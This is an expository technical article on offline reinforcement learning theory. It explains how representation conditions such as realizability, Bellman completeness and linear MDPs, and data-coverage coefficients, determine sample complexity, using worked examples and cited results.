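# Sample complexity of offline reinforcement learning: all-policy and single-policy coverage under realizability, Bellman completeness and linear MDPs

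## What is offline reinforcement learning, and what do the representation conditions demand?

Offline reinforcement learning learns how to act well from a fixed dataset of past decisions. In ordinary, or online, reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions, sees what follows and adjusts. An offline learner has only a record of the situations that arose, the actions taken, the rewards, and what happened next. It cannot try the actions that nobody took. Older papers call this batch reinforcement learning.

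Demand for offline reinforcement learning comes largely from settings where the environment includes people. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as examples. Accurate simulators of patients or students are hard to build, and an online algorithm, which knows little at the start, would make its early mistakes on real people. Collecting logs of normal operation avoids this risk because it doesn't change how decisions are made.

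The drawback is that the learner cannot collect more data to fill gaps in its log. Guarantees therefore require conditions. Some concern which states and actions the data cover and what format the data arrive in. Others concern representation, meaning the set of functions the learner can use to describe the problem. The representation conditions have similar names and are easy to confuse, but the amount of data a learner needs depends heavily on which of them holds.

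### Episodes, policies and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process. In its finite-horizon form an episode lasts $H$ steps. At step $h$ the agent is in a state $s_h$, picks an action $a_h$, receives a reward $r_h(s_h,a_h)$ between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state that follows the distribution $P_h(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)$. "Markov" means that this distribution depends on the current state and action alone, whatever happened earlier. Every episode starts from the same state $s_1$. (This costs nothing, since one extra step at the front can produce a random start.)

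A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action, for every step and state. The return of an episode is the sum of its $H$ rewards, so it lies between 0 and $H$. The action-value function of $\pi$ is the expected return from step $h$ onwards for an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ after that:

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i=h+1}^{H} r_i(s_i,a_i)\,\Big|\,s_h=s,\,a_h=a\Big].$$

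The state value $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ over actions $a$ drawn from $\pi$, and $V_1^\pi(s_1)$ is the expected return of the episode. An optimal policy $\pi^*$ achieves the highest value from every state. Its action-value function is $Q^*$, and an agent that knows $Q^*$ can act optimally by picking the action with the largest $Q^*$ value at each step.

Most algorithms compute these functions backwards, one step at a time. The operation that does this is the Bellman backup. It takes a function $f$ of the next step's state-action pairs and returns a function of the current step's pairs. There is one version for each policy and one for optimal behaviour:

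$$(\mathcal{T}_h^\pi f)(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[\sum_{a'}\pi_{h+1}(a'\mid s')\,f(s',a')\Big],$$

$$(\mathcal{T}_h f)(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[\max_{a'} f(s',a')\Big].$$

Applying $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ backwards from step $H$ to step 1, starting with the zero function after the last step, gives exactly $Q^\pi$. Applying $\mathcal{T}$ instead gives $Q^*$.

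The occupancy $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ visits the pair $(s,a)$ at step $h$. A policy's value is the sum of occupancy times reward over all steps and pairs, so two policies can differ in value only if their occupancies differ. Coverage coefficients compare a policy's occupancies with the distribution of the data.

The goal is a small suboptimality, $V_1^{\pi}(s_1)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that the algorithm returns and $\pi$ is a comparator. The comparator may be the optimal policy or just a good policy that the data cover. Some papers, including Jiang and Xie's survey, use an infinite-horizon process in which a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, for some discount factor $\gamma<1$. Rewards much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away then hardly matter, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $H$ as the effective horizon.

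### Loose transitions and complete trajectories

Offline data come in two main formats. One consists of separately drawn transitions. For each step $h$, each sample contains a state-action pair drawn independently from a fixed distribution $\mu_h$, together with its reward and next state. The sampled state need not be one that the previous step could have led to, and the dataset does not record what happens after the next state.

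The other format is trajectory data, which consists of many whole episodes, each generated by running the same behaviour policy from $s_1$ to the end. Trajectories can be cut into transitions, and theorists often treat these transitions as independent. Jiang and Xie call this a standard simplification. Without it, the analysis has to track the dependence between transitions from the same episode.

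But cutting up episodes also discards information. In a whole episode, the sum of the rewards after step $h$ is an unbiased sample of the behaviour policy's value at $(s_h,a_h)$, and one can see which states tend to follow which over several steps. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan point out in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* that samples from the behaviour policy's occupancy at each separate step hide these dependencies, and that samples from an arbitrary distribution over state-action pairs are weaker still. Under all-policy realizability, one of the conditions below, whether efficient learning is possible depends on the data format.

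One trajectory contains $H$ transitions, so $n$ trajectories contain $nH$ transitions. A comparison of sample sizes across the two formats is off by a factor of $H$ unless they are converted to the same unit.

### What a sample bound is

An upper bound on sample complexity means that a particular algorithm, given $n$ samples, reaches suboptimality $\varepsilon$ on every problem that satisfies the stated conditions. The guarantee holds with high probability rather than always, because an unrepresentative dataset can mislead any algorithm. A lower bound means that every algorithm with fewer than $n$ samples fails to reach that suboptimality on some problem satisfying the conditions, though the hard problem may differ from one algorithm to the next. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) describes the research programme as narrowing the gap from both sides, with better algorithms lowering the upper bound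 and harder counterexamples raising the lower one. An algorithm is minimax optimal if its upper bound matches the lower bound.

Papers usually prove a bound on the error first and convert it afterwards. Suppose the suboptimality after $n$ samples is at most $K/\sqrt n$, where $K$ collects everything that does not depend on $n$. To guarantee $\varepsilon$ it is enough that

$$\frac{K}{\sqrt n}\le\varepsilon\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{K^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

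If the error shrinks like $K/\sqrt{n}$, reaching error $\varepsilon$ takes about $K^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples, so halving the permitted error quadruples the data. Every factor in $K$ is also squared, so an $H^2$ in the error becomes $H^4$ in the sample size, and the square root of a coverage coefficient becomes the coefficient itself. If the error shrinks only like $K/n^{1/3}$, the sample size grows to about $K^3/\varepsilon^3$, which is much larger for small $\varepsilon$.

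It is tempting to look only at the power of $\varepsilon$ and treat $K$ as a constant. Jiang and Xie have an example of why that goes wrong. Importance sampling estimates the value of a target policy by reweighting each logged trajectory. The weight is the product, over all steps, of the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by the behaviour policy's probability of it. If that ratio never exceeds $C$ at any single step, the estimation error is of order

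$$V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C^{H}\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The required $n$ is then of order $C^H V_{\max}^2\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ looks harmless. But take two actions, a behaviour policy that flips a fair coin and a target policy that never randomizes. Then $C=2$, and at $H=30$ the factor $C^H$ is already above a billion. This happens even in a process with one state, where a modest dataset plainly contains all the information needed. The method ignores states altogether and treats every sequence of actions as a case of its own, whereas methods that estimate value functions can pool all the episodes that pass through the same state.

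"Polynomial sample complexity" rules out such bounds. It means that the required $n$ grows no faster than some polynomial in the horizon $H$, the feature dimension $d$ (the number of features, explained below), $1/\varepsilon$ and, where the data condition has one, the coverage coefficient. Che also includes the number of actions in this list, but Tkachuk and colleagues do not. A lower bound that is exponential in $H$, or that grows with the number of states, counts as a negative result.

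### Why the number of states has to drop out

With few states, an analyst can keep a table with one entry per state-action pair and estimate each entry from its own samples. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the table's size. Jamieson's University of Washington course slides, *Lecture 12*, quote a requirement of about $|S||A|H^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, even with a simulator that can be queried at any pair. The slides put the number of possible Atari frames at around $10^{60{,}000}$, so no dataset will contain them all.

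Nor can a cleverer tabular algorithm escape. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, draw the moral from the known lower bounds for tables: without further structure in the problem, a large state space is out of reach whatever the method. So the sample size has to depend on something other than $|S|$. (Once it does, Jiang and Xie remark, the extension from finite to continuous state spaces is mostly a formality.)

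Function approximation supplies the something. The learner commits to a class of candidate functions and looks for the value function inside it. In the linear case, which is where most of the sharp results are, each pair comes with a known vector of $d$ numbers, its features $\phi_h(s,a)$, and the class at step $h$ is

$$\mathcal{F}_h=\{(s,a)\mapsto\phi_h(s,a)^\top w\;:\;w\in\mathbb{R}^d\}.$$

The features might be polynomials or the last layer of a pretrained, frozen neural network. They might also be indicators, one per state-action pair, which gives the tabular case with $d=|S||A|$. Ideally, $d$ is far smaller than that.

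In supervised learning, if the target function lies in a linear class and the data spread out over all $d$ feature directions, ordinary regression finds it with polynomially many samples. Reinforcement learning is different because the data do not include the target values $Q^*_h(s,a)$. Fitted Q-iteration, the basic algorithm, constructs substitute targets. Working backwards from step $H$, it regresses $r+\max_{a'}\hat f_{h+1}(s',a')$ on the features at step $h$, where $\hat f_{h+1}$ is its estimate for the next step. The average of that regression target is the backup $\mathcal{T}_h\hat f_{h+1}$. The regression is an ordinary one if the backup lies in $\mathcal{F}_h$, but otherwise least squares introduces a bias that carries into the next regression.

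Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that the version of this algorithm for a single policy can diverge even with infinite data, exact minimization and a one-dimensional class that contains the true value function. A small example shows how. Suppose every step has two states, with features 1 and 2 and one action each. Both states lead to the state with feature 2, and every reward is zero. The true value is then zero everywhere, which the weight 0 represents perfectly. Suppose also that half the data come from each state and that the estimated weight for the next step is $w$, a small nonzero number. The regression target is $2w$ at both states, so the new weight $w'$ minimizes $(w'-2w)^2+(2w'-2w)^2$, which gives $w'=\tfrac65 w$. The error grows by a fifth with each step backwards, and by a factor of about 9,100 over 50 steps.

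### The conditions, with their formulas

The least that one could ask is $Q^*$-realizability. For each step $h$ there is a weight vector $w_h^*$ with

$$Q_h^*(s,a)=\phi_h(s,a)^\top w_h^*\quad\text{for all }(s,a).$$

All-policy realizability asks this of everybody. For every policy $\pi$ and every step $h$ there is a $w_h^\pi$ with

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a)=\phi_h(s,a)^\top w_h^\pi\quad\text{for all }(s,a).$$

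The policies here include absurd ones, and ones that treat two states differently for no reason. That will matter in the examples.

Bellman completeness is a condition on the class rather than on particular value functions. For every step $h$ and every $w$ there is a $w'$ with

$$\phi_h(s,a)^\top w'=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[\max_{a'}\phi_{h+1}(s',a')^\top w\Big]\quad\text{for all }(s,a).$$

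The new vector $w'$ may depend on $w$. (The formula in Che's tutorial introduces $w'$ before $w$, which would force every function to have the same backup.) Fitted Q-iteration needs this condition so that each of its regressions has a target inside the class.

Since exact closure is a lot to hope for, there is also a measure of how far a class falls short. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, define the inherent Bellman error as

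$$\mathcal{I}=\max_h\;\sup_{w\in\mathcal{B}_{h+1}}\;\inf_{w'\in\mathcal{B}_h}\;\sup_{(s,a)}\Big|\phi_h(s,a)^\top w'-(\mathcal{T}_h f_w)(s,a)\Big|,$$

where $f_w$ is the function with weight $w$, and $\mathcal{B}_h$ holds the weights whose functions stay within a fixed range $[-D,D]$. In words: take the function whose backup is hardest to approximate, approximate it as well as the class allows, and report the largest remaining gap. Zero means Bellman completeness on that range. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the same idea but bound the gap by half of their error parameter $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}$, so their number is twice as large for the same problem when the range is the same.

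Policy completeness, also known as Bellman restricted closedness, replaces the maximum with a policy's own choice. For every policy $\pi$ in a stated set $\Pi$, every step $h$ and every $w$, there is a $w'$ with

$$\phi_h(s,a)^\top w'=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[\sum_{a'}\pi_{h+1}(a'\mid s')\,\phi_{h+1}(s',a')^\top w\Big]\quad\text{for all }(s,a).$$

What this condition requires depends on the set of policies. The set may include all policies or only softmax policies, which choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of a linear score. Some papers use "linear Bellman completeness" to mean policy completeness. Golowich and Moitra rightly object to this, since the two conditions support different theorems.

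The linear MDP goes below value functions to the process itself. There are $d$ unknown signed measures over next states, collected in a vector $\mu_h$, and an unknown vector $\theta_h$, such that

$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\phi_h(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s'),\qquad r_h(s,a)=\phi_h(s,a)^\top\theta_h.$$

The condition is easy to picture when each feature vector has non-negative entries that sum to one. The next state is then drawn from a mixture of $d$ fixed distributions, in proportions that the learner knows. These distributions are unknown and can be arbitrarily complicated, so the condition does not reduce the dynamics to a small table of parameters. It is still severe, because two state-action pairs with the same features must have the same distribution over next states.

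### Which condition implies which

A linear MDP satisfies everything else on the list. For any function $f$ and any policy $\pi$, put the formula for $P_h$ into the backup and pull the features out:

$$(\mathcal{T}_h^\pi f)(s,a)=\phi_h(s,a)^\top\Big(\theta_h+\int \sum_{a'}\pi_{h+1}(a'\mid s')f(s',a')\,d\mu_h(s')\Big).$$

The function $f$ does not have to be linear. Jin and colleagues apply this identity to $f=Q^\pi_{h+1}$ to show that every policy's value is linear. Replacing the average over $a'$ with the maximum gives Bellman completeness.

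Policy completeness for the set of all policies is the next strongest condition. It implies all-policy realizability, by repeatedly applying each policy's backup starting from the zero function. It also implies Bellman completeness, because for any $w$, the backup of $f_w$ under its greedy policy equals the optimal backup of $f_w$. $Q^*$-realizability is the weakest condition. All-policy realizability implies it because the optimal policy is among the policies covered, and Bellman completeness implies it by repeated optimal backups from zero.

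Zanette and colleagues proved that neither all-policy realizability nor Bellman completeness implies the other, and two of the examples below show this with very little mathematics.

Adding functions to a class can break completeness, although it never breaks realizability. If $Q^*$ was in the smaller class, it is also in the larger one, but each added function has a new backup that must also lie in the class. For example, when all rewards are zero, the class containing only the zero function is Bellman complete. If we add another function, its backup may lie outside the class. In supervised learning, the usual remedy for a poor fit is a richer class, which at worst requires some extra data. In offline reinforcement learning, a bigger network may satisfy the completeness assumption less well than a smaller one, and Jiang and Xie count this among the reasons why choosing a model offline is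 so hard.

### Three small examples

All three examples have two steps and one-dimensional features. The first state has two actions, $a$ and $b$, both with feature 1 and zero reward. Action $a$ leads to state $u$, and action $b$ leads to state $v$. A first-step function is therefore linear exactly when it gives $a$ and $b$ the same value, $w$. The examples differ only in $u$ and $v$.

**Example 1.** Let $u$ and $v$ have one action each, with features 1 and 2, and let all rewards be zero. Every policy's value function is then zero, which the weight 0 represents, so all-policy realizability holds. The second-step function with weight 1 equals 1 at $u$ and 2 at $v$, so its backup is 1 for $a$ and 2 for $b$. The backup is outside the class because these values differ. The closest function in the class assigns 1.5 to both, an error of $\tfrac12$ on each. For a general weight $w$ the error is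 $|w|/2$, so the inherent Bellman error would be infinite here if its definition did not limit the range of the functions. With values in $[-1,1]$, the largest permitted weight is $\tfrac12$, and the inherent Bellman error is $\tfrac14$.

**Example 2.** Let $u$ and $v$ have two actions each, one with feature and reward $+1$ and the other with feature and reward $-1$. The second-step rewards are linear, with weight 1. A second-step function with weight $w$ takes the values $w$ and $-w$ at both states, so its maximum is $|w|$ at both. The backup is $|w|$ for $a$ and $|w|$ for $b$, which is the linear function with weight $|w|$. Bellman completeness holds. But consider the policy that picks the $+1$ action at $u$ and the $-1$ action at $v$. Its value at the first step is $+1$ for $a$ and $-1$ for $b$, and no single number fits. So all-policy realizability fails. (Negative rewards break the convention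 that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Using 1 and 0 instead of $+1$ and $-1$, for features and rewards alike, repairs this; the maximum becomes $\max(w,0)$ and the argument goes through unchanged.)

The failure in Example 1 comes from a function that is not the value function of any policy, and all-policy realizability does not restrict such functions. The failure in Example 2 comes from a policy that takes a bad action at $v$, and Bellman completeness concerns only policies that are greedy for some function in the class.

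**Example 3.** Let $u$ and $v$ have one action each, both with feature 1 and both with the same reward $r$. Every policy has value $r$ at both steps, and the weight $r$ represents it. The backup of the function with weight $w$ is $w$ for both $a$ and $b$, so the class is closed. Both conditions hold, and so does policy completeness for all policies. Yet this is not a linear MDP. Linearity of the transitions would require a number $\mu(u)$ with

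$$P(u\mid a)=1\cdot\mu(u)=1\quad\text{and}\quad P(u\mid b)=1\cdot\mu(u)=0,$$

and there is no such number.

### Linear MDPs are not the intersection

Example 3 contradicts a statement in Che's tutorial. A diagram there shows Bellman completeness and all-policy realizability as overlapping regions, and the caption on the overlap reads, "Their intersection forms the strongest assumption among these, called the linear MDP assumption." Every linear MDP does lie in the overlap, but so do some processes that are not linear MDPs. A theorem proved for linear MDPs therefore does not automatically cover every problem with both properties, which matters to anyone who uses the diagram to look up results.

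The states $u$ and $v$ in Example 3 are duplicates, with the same feature and the same reward. If we merge them into one state, both actions lead to it with probability one, which is linear. The caption might therefore be right that the intersection is the linear MDP, provided duplicates are merged first.

It isn't, as a construction by Golowich and Moitra shows. Adapted to this set-up, it gives $u$ three actions with features 1, 0 and $-1$, gives $v$ three actions with features 1, 1 and $-1$, and sets all rewards to zero. The states $u$ and $v$ now have different features. Every policy's value is zero, hence linear. The maximum over actions of a linear function with weight $w$ is $|w|$ at both states, so Bellman completeness holds too. But $a$ and $b$ still share a feature and lead to different states, so the process is not a linear MDP.

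This process lacks policy completeness. For the function with weight 1 and a policy that picks the action with feature 0 at $u$ and an action with feature 1 at $v$, the backup is 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. Golowich and Moitra designed the example so that completeness fails even if only softmax policies are considered. A softmax policy with weight 1 has an average feature of about 0.58 at $u$ and 0.87 at $v$, so the backup again gives $a$ and $b$ different values.

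| Actions at $u$ and $v$ | Every policy's value is linear | Bellman complete | Complete for all policies | Linear MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One each; features 1 and 2; zero reward | yes | no | no | no |
| Two each; features and rewards $+1$ and $-1$ | no | yes | no | no |
| Three each; features 1, 0, $-1$ and 1, 1, $-1$; zero reward | yes | yes | no | no |
| One each; feature 1; equal reward | yes | yes | yes | no |

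### When closure does force a linear MDP

In the last row of the table, the linear class is closed under the backup of every policy, but the MDP is not linear. Jin and colleagues rule this case out in their Proposition 5.1 by assuming that there are finitely many states and that each state has at least two actions with different feature vectors. Under these assumptions, closure under the backup of every policy implies that the transitions are linear in the features.

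The proof is short. Pick any state $x$ that the process might enter next, and two actions there, $c$ and $\bar c$, with different features. Because the features differ, some weight vector $w$ gives the two actions values that differ by exactly 1. Now take two policies that agree everywhere except at $x$, where one plays $c$ and the other plays $\bar c$. Back up the function $f_w$ under each policy and subtract. The rewards cancel, every next state other than $x$ cancels, and what remains is

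$$(\mathcal{T}_h^{\pi_1}f_w)(s,a)-(\mathcal{T}_h^{\pi_2}f_w)(s,a)=P_h(x\mid s,a)\cdot 1.$$

Both backups are linear in $\phi_h(s,a)$ by assumption, so their difference is too, which gives $P_h(x\mid s,a)=\phi_h(s,a)^\top\mu_h(x)$ for some vector $\mu_h(x)$. Since $x$ was arbitrary, this holds for every next state. The rewards are also linear because they are the backup of the zero function.

The argument relies on being able to change a policy at one state while keeping it fixed at all others. In Example 3, $u$ and $v$ have only one action each, so the policy cannot be changed at either state and the argument does not apply. In the three-action example, the features differ across actions within each state, but closure fails for some of the policies that the proof needs.

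Golowich and Moitra describe the requirement of two distinct feature vectors per state as mild, and it is for most problems with real choices between actions. They conclude that policy completeness over all policies is much closer to the linear MDP than to Bellman completeness. The proof does not apply to smaller sets of policies, such as softmax policies, and policy completeness over these sets may be incomparable with Bellman completeness. Several of the strongest guarantees for data that cover only a single good policy rely on policy completeness over such a smaller set.

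## What does it mean for data to cover a policy, and why is covering one policy more practical?

A dataset covers a policy if it contains enough examples of the states the policy reaches and the actions it takes there. Theorists measure this with a coverage coefficient, and a learner needs more data when the coefficient is larger. The oldest version of the coefficient compares probabilities one state-action pair at a time. Newer versions compare feature vectors, which is a weaker requirement on the data.

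### Density ratios

Let $\mu_h$ be the distribution of state-action pairs in the data at step $h$. The concentrability coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ visits a pair more often than the data do:

$$C_\pi=\max_h\,\sup_{(s,a)}\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)},\qquad C_{\mathrm{all}}=\sup_\pi C_\pi.$$

$C_\pi$ is infinite if $\pi$ visits a pair that never occurs in the data, but pairs that $\pi$ never visits don't affect it. Both distributions sum to one, so $C_\pi$ is at least 1, and it equals 1 when the data come from $\pi$ itself. All-policy coverage means $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ is moderate, and single-policy coverage means $C_\pi$ is moderate for one good policy.

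The ratio is useful because it converts errors on the data into errors where the policy goes. For any function $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_h^\pi}[g^2]\le C_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_h}[g^2],$$

since each term in the sum on the left is at most $C_\pi$ times the matching term on the right. Regression controls the average squared error over the data. If that average is 0.01 and $C_\pi$ is 8, the average over the pairs that $\pi$ visits is at most 0.08. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove bounds in which the sample size grows in proportion to $C_{\mathrm{all}}$.

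The two coefficients can differ greatly even with one state and two actions. Suppose the behaviour policy picks the good action 99% of the time. The policy that always picks the good action has $C_\pi=1/0.99$, about 1.01. The policy that always picks the bad action has a coefficient of 100, so $C_{\mathrm{all}}=100$. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) uses a similar two-armed example to argue against requiring all-policy coverage. A good policy is easy to find in such an example, but the theorem's coefficient depends on the bad action, which a good policy avoids.

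### How small the all-policy coefficient can be

A better data distribution can lower $C_{\mathrm{all}}$, but only to a limit set by the environment. By definition, $C_{\mathrm{all}}\,\mu_h(s,a)\ge\sup_\pi d_h^\pi(s,a)$ for every pair. Summing over all pairs, and using the fact that $\mu_h$ sums to one, gives

$$C_{\mathrm{all}}\;\ge\;\sum_{(s,a)}\sup_\pi d_h^\pi(s,a).$$

At step $h$, drawing data in proportion to $\sup_\pi d_h^\pi(s,a)$ minimizes the all-policy coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio of any policy's visitation probability $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ to the probability of $(s,a)$ in the data. The minimum is $\sum_{s,a} \sup_\pi d_h^\pi(s,a)$, which *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls cumulative reachability. This sum is small when different policies visit mostly the same state-action pairs and large when they visit different ones.

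In some large problems the limit is low. Chen and Jiang consider a robot that sees images of a grid world. The number of possible images is enormous, but each image depends only on a hidden grid cell, so some data distribution achieves a $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ no larger than the number of cells times the number of actions. In a linear MDP the limit is at most $d|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Jiang and Xie sketch the reason. The state distributions that policies can produce at a given step all lie in a $d$-dimensional space, so one can choose $d$ of them such that every other is a combination with coefficients between $-1$ and 1. No state distribution then exceeds $d$ times the average of those $d$, and choosing actions uniformly multiplies this bound by $|\mathcal{A}|$.

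Such a distribution exists, but a given log need not resemble it.

### A binary tree of depth 20

Now take an environment where nothing overlaps. An episode has 20 steps with two actions each, and the state is the full list of actions so far. The transitions are deterministic, so the states form a binary tree. At step 20 there are $2^{19}$ states and $2^{20}$ state-action pairs, and for each pair some policy reaches it with certainty. Every term in the sum above is therefore 1, and

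$$C_{\mathrm{all}}\ge 2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$$

whatever the data distribution. (Equivalently, some pair has probability at most $2^{-20}$ in the data, and some policy always goes there.)

Suppose that one action at each state is the right one, that the behaviour policy takes it with probability 0.9, and that the only reward is 1 for completing the path of 20 right actions. Let $\pi$ be the policy that always takes the right action. At step $h$ it is certain to be on the right path, whereas the behaviour policy is still there with probability $0.9^h$. The ratio is largest at the last step:

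$$C_\pi=0.9^{-20}\approx 8.2.$$

The behaviour policy completes the path in only 12% of episodes, so its value is 0.12, while the value of $\pi$ is 1. A comparator can therefore have a coefficient of only 8.2 and still achieve about eight times the value of the policy that collected the data. The same data have an enormous $C_{\mathrm{all}}$, because the policy that always takes the wrong action has a coefficient of $0.1^{-20}=10^{20}$.

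The tree is the worst case for a given behaviour policy because paths never rejoin after they split. If all the states at each step merge into one, the ratio depends only on the current action, $C_\pi$ falls to $1/0.9\approx1.1$, and $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ falls to 10. Chen and Jiang conclude that concentrability is perhaps more a property of the environment than of the data.

### Coverage measured in features

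When a learner uses linear functions of $d$ known features, data from one state can be informative about another. That motivates coefficients that compare features instead of individual pairs. Assume that every feature vector has length at most 1, and write

$$\Sigma_h=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_h}[\phi_h\phi_h^\top],\qquad \Sigma_h^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{d_h^\pi}[\phi_h\phi_h^\top]$$

for the feature covariance matrices of the data and of the policy (without subtracting the mean, as is usual in this literature).

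Che's feature coverage condition requires the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_h$ to be at least some $\lambda>0$ at every step, so the data vary in every feature direction. The condition doesn't refer to any policy. The eigenvalues sum to at most 1, so $\lambda$ can't exceed $1/d$. In the tabular case, with one indicator feature per state-action pair, the smallest eigenvalue is the probability of the rarest pair.

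**Relative condition number.** This asks the data to cover only the directions that $\pi$ uses, in proportion to how much it uses them:

$$\kappa_\pi=\max_h\,\sup_{u}\frac{u^\top\Sigma_h^\pi u}{u^\top\Sigma_h u}.$$

The coefficient $\kappa_\pi$ is the smallest number for which $\kappa_\pi\Sigma_h-\Sigma_h^\pi$ has no negative eigenvalue at any step $h$, which is why it is also called covariance domination.

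**Mean feature.** Let $\bar\phi_h^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{d_h^\pi}[\phi_h]$ be the average feature vector of $\pi$ at step $h$. The data need to cover only that one direction per step:

$$m_\pi=\max_h\,(\bar\phi_h^\pi)^\top\Sigma_h^{-1}\bar\phi_h^\pi=\max_h\,\sup_u\frac{(u^\top\bar\phi_h^\pi)^2}{u^\top\Sigma_h u}.$$

The expression on the right is defined even when $\Sigma_h$ has no inverse, if we take $0/0$ to be 0. Golowich and Moitra describe a bound on a coefficient of this type as essentially the weakest coverage assumption in the literature.

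The ranking takes three short steps. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so $u^\top\Sigma_h^\pi u\ge(u^\top\bar\phi_h^\pi)^2$, and hence $m_\pi\le\kappa_\pi$. Putting $g=u^\top\phi_h$ into the error inequality above gives $\kappa_\pi\le C_\pi$. Finally, $u^\top\Sigma_h^\pi u\le\|u\|^2$ because features have length at most 1, while $u^\top\Sigma_h u\ge\lambda\|u\|^2$. Together,

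$$m_\pi\;\le\;\kappa_\pi\;\le\;\min\{C_\pi,\,1/\lambda\}.$$

Bounding a coefficient further to the left is a weaker condition on the data. Neither a density-ratio bound nor an eigenvalue bound implies the other. If one feature is always zero, then $\lambda=0$ however well the data cover the states. Conversely, the density ratio can be extremely large even when $\lambda$ is close to its maximum.

For example, suppose that at step 20 in the tree, the right action has feature $(1,0)$ and the wrong action has feature $(0,1)$ at every state. Under the earlier behaviour policy, $\Sigma_{20}$ is diagonal with entries 0.9 and 0.1, so $\lambda=0.1$ at that step and no policy's condition number there exceeds 10.

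| Policy, measured at step 20 | Density ratio | Relative condition number | Squared norm of mean feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 8.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Both actions equally likely | $9.5\times10^{13}$ | 5 | 2.8 |
| Always wrong | $10^{20}$ | 10 | 10 |

These small numbers are useful only if the representation is correct. The two features have the same values for the right action at all 524,288 states of step 20. If the reward depends only on the last action, data from those states can be pooled. If the reward comes only at the end of the right path, no linear function of these features fits it, and feature coverage does not help. Even features that can fit every policy's value function are not enough to make feature coverage work, as a later section explains.

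Data can cover a policy's mean feature without covering the individual features the policy visits. Suppose a policy visits features $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0.6,-0.8)$ equally often, and every feature in the data is $(1,0)$. The policy's mean feature is $(0.6,0)$, so $m_\pi=0.36$. But $\kappa_\pi$ is infinite, because the second coordinate is always zero in the data. Jiang and Xie point out that such data can support an accurate estimate of the policy's overall value. Estimating its value function accurately at each state-action pair requires something like a bounded $\kappa_\pi$.

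Some algorithms cannot exploit this cancellation, and their bounds contain $\mathbb{E}_{d_h^\pi}\big[\sqrt{\phi_h^\top\Sigma_h^{-1}\phi_h}\big]$, with the norm inside the expectation. The square of this expectation is at least the mean-feature coefficient at that step and at most $d\kappa_\pi$, so translating such a bound into density ratios can add an extra factor of $d$. Golowich and Moitra's coefficient is also scaled differently, because it sums unsquared norms over the steps and normalizes by the total number of transitions. If the data are spread equally over steps, it can reach $H^{3/2}\sqrt{m_\pi}$. For $H=20$, this is about 89 even when $m_\pi=1$, a value that $m_\pi$ never exceeds when the data come from $\pi$ itself.

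For nonlinear function classes, an analogous measure is the largest ratio, over functions $f$ in the class, of the mean squared Bellman error under the policy to that under the data, where the Bellman error is $f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f$. *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs* (2023) presents it alongside three feature-based measures.

Two theorems can seem to conflict when they measure coverage differently. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) proves that realizability suffices for learning under a very strong form of concentrability. Several other papers prove that learning is impossible with realizability, but they assume only a weak, feature-based form of concentrability, so the results are consistent.

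### Why some coverage is unavoidable

Chen and Jiang prove that in some environments no choice of data distribution helps the learner, a less trivial result than showing that it fails when its data leaves out important states. They use a tree with $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions per state and depth $H$. Every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability $\tfrac12$, except one, which gives it with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. Each choice of the special leaf defines a different problem, so the family contains $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ problems.

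The learner knows the tree and has a class of functions containing $Q^*$ for every problem in the family, so realizability holds. A second class contains all the Bellman backups of functions in the first, which gives Bellman completeness in a two-class form. These classes are not large by the usual measure. For a binary tree of depth 20, the logarithm of the size of the first is about 14. Yet finding the special leaf is the same as finding the best of $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ slot machines, which takes on the order of

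$$\frac{|\mathcal{A}|^H\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples even for a learner that explores freely. An offline learner cannot do better. The transitions are known and deterministic, so an exploring learner could collect a sample from any data distribution and then run any offline algorithm on it. With two actions, 20 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the expression is above 100 million before the logarithm and constants. The theorem does not contradict upper bounds proportional to $C_{\mathrm{all}}$, since $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ is exponential here as well.

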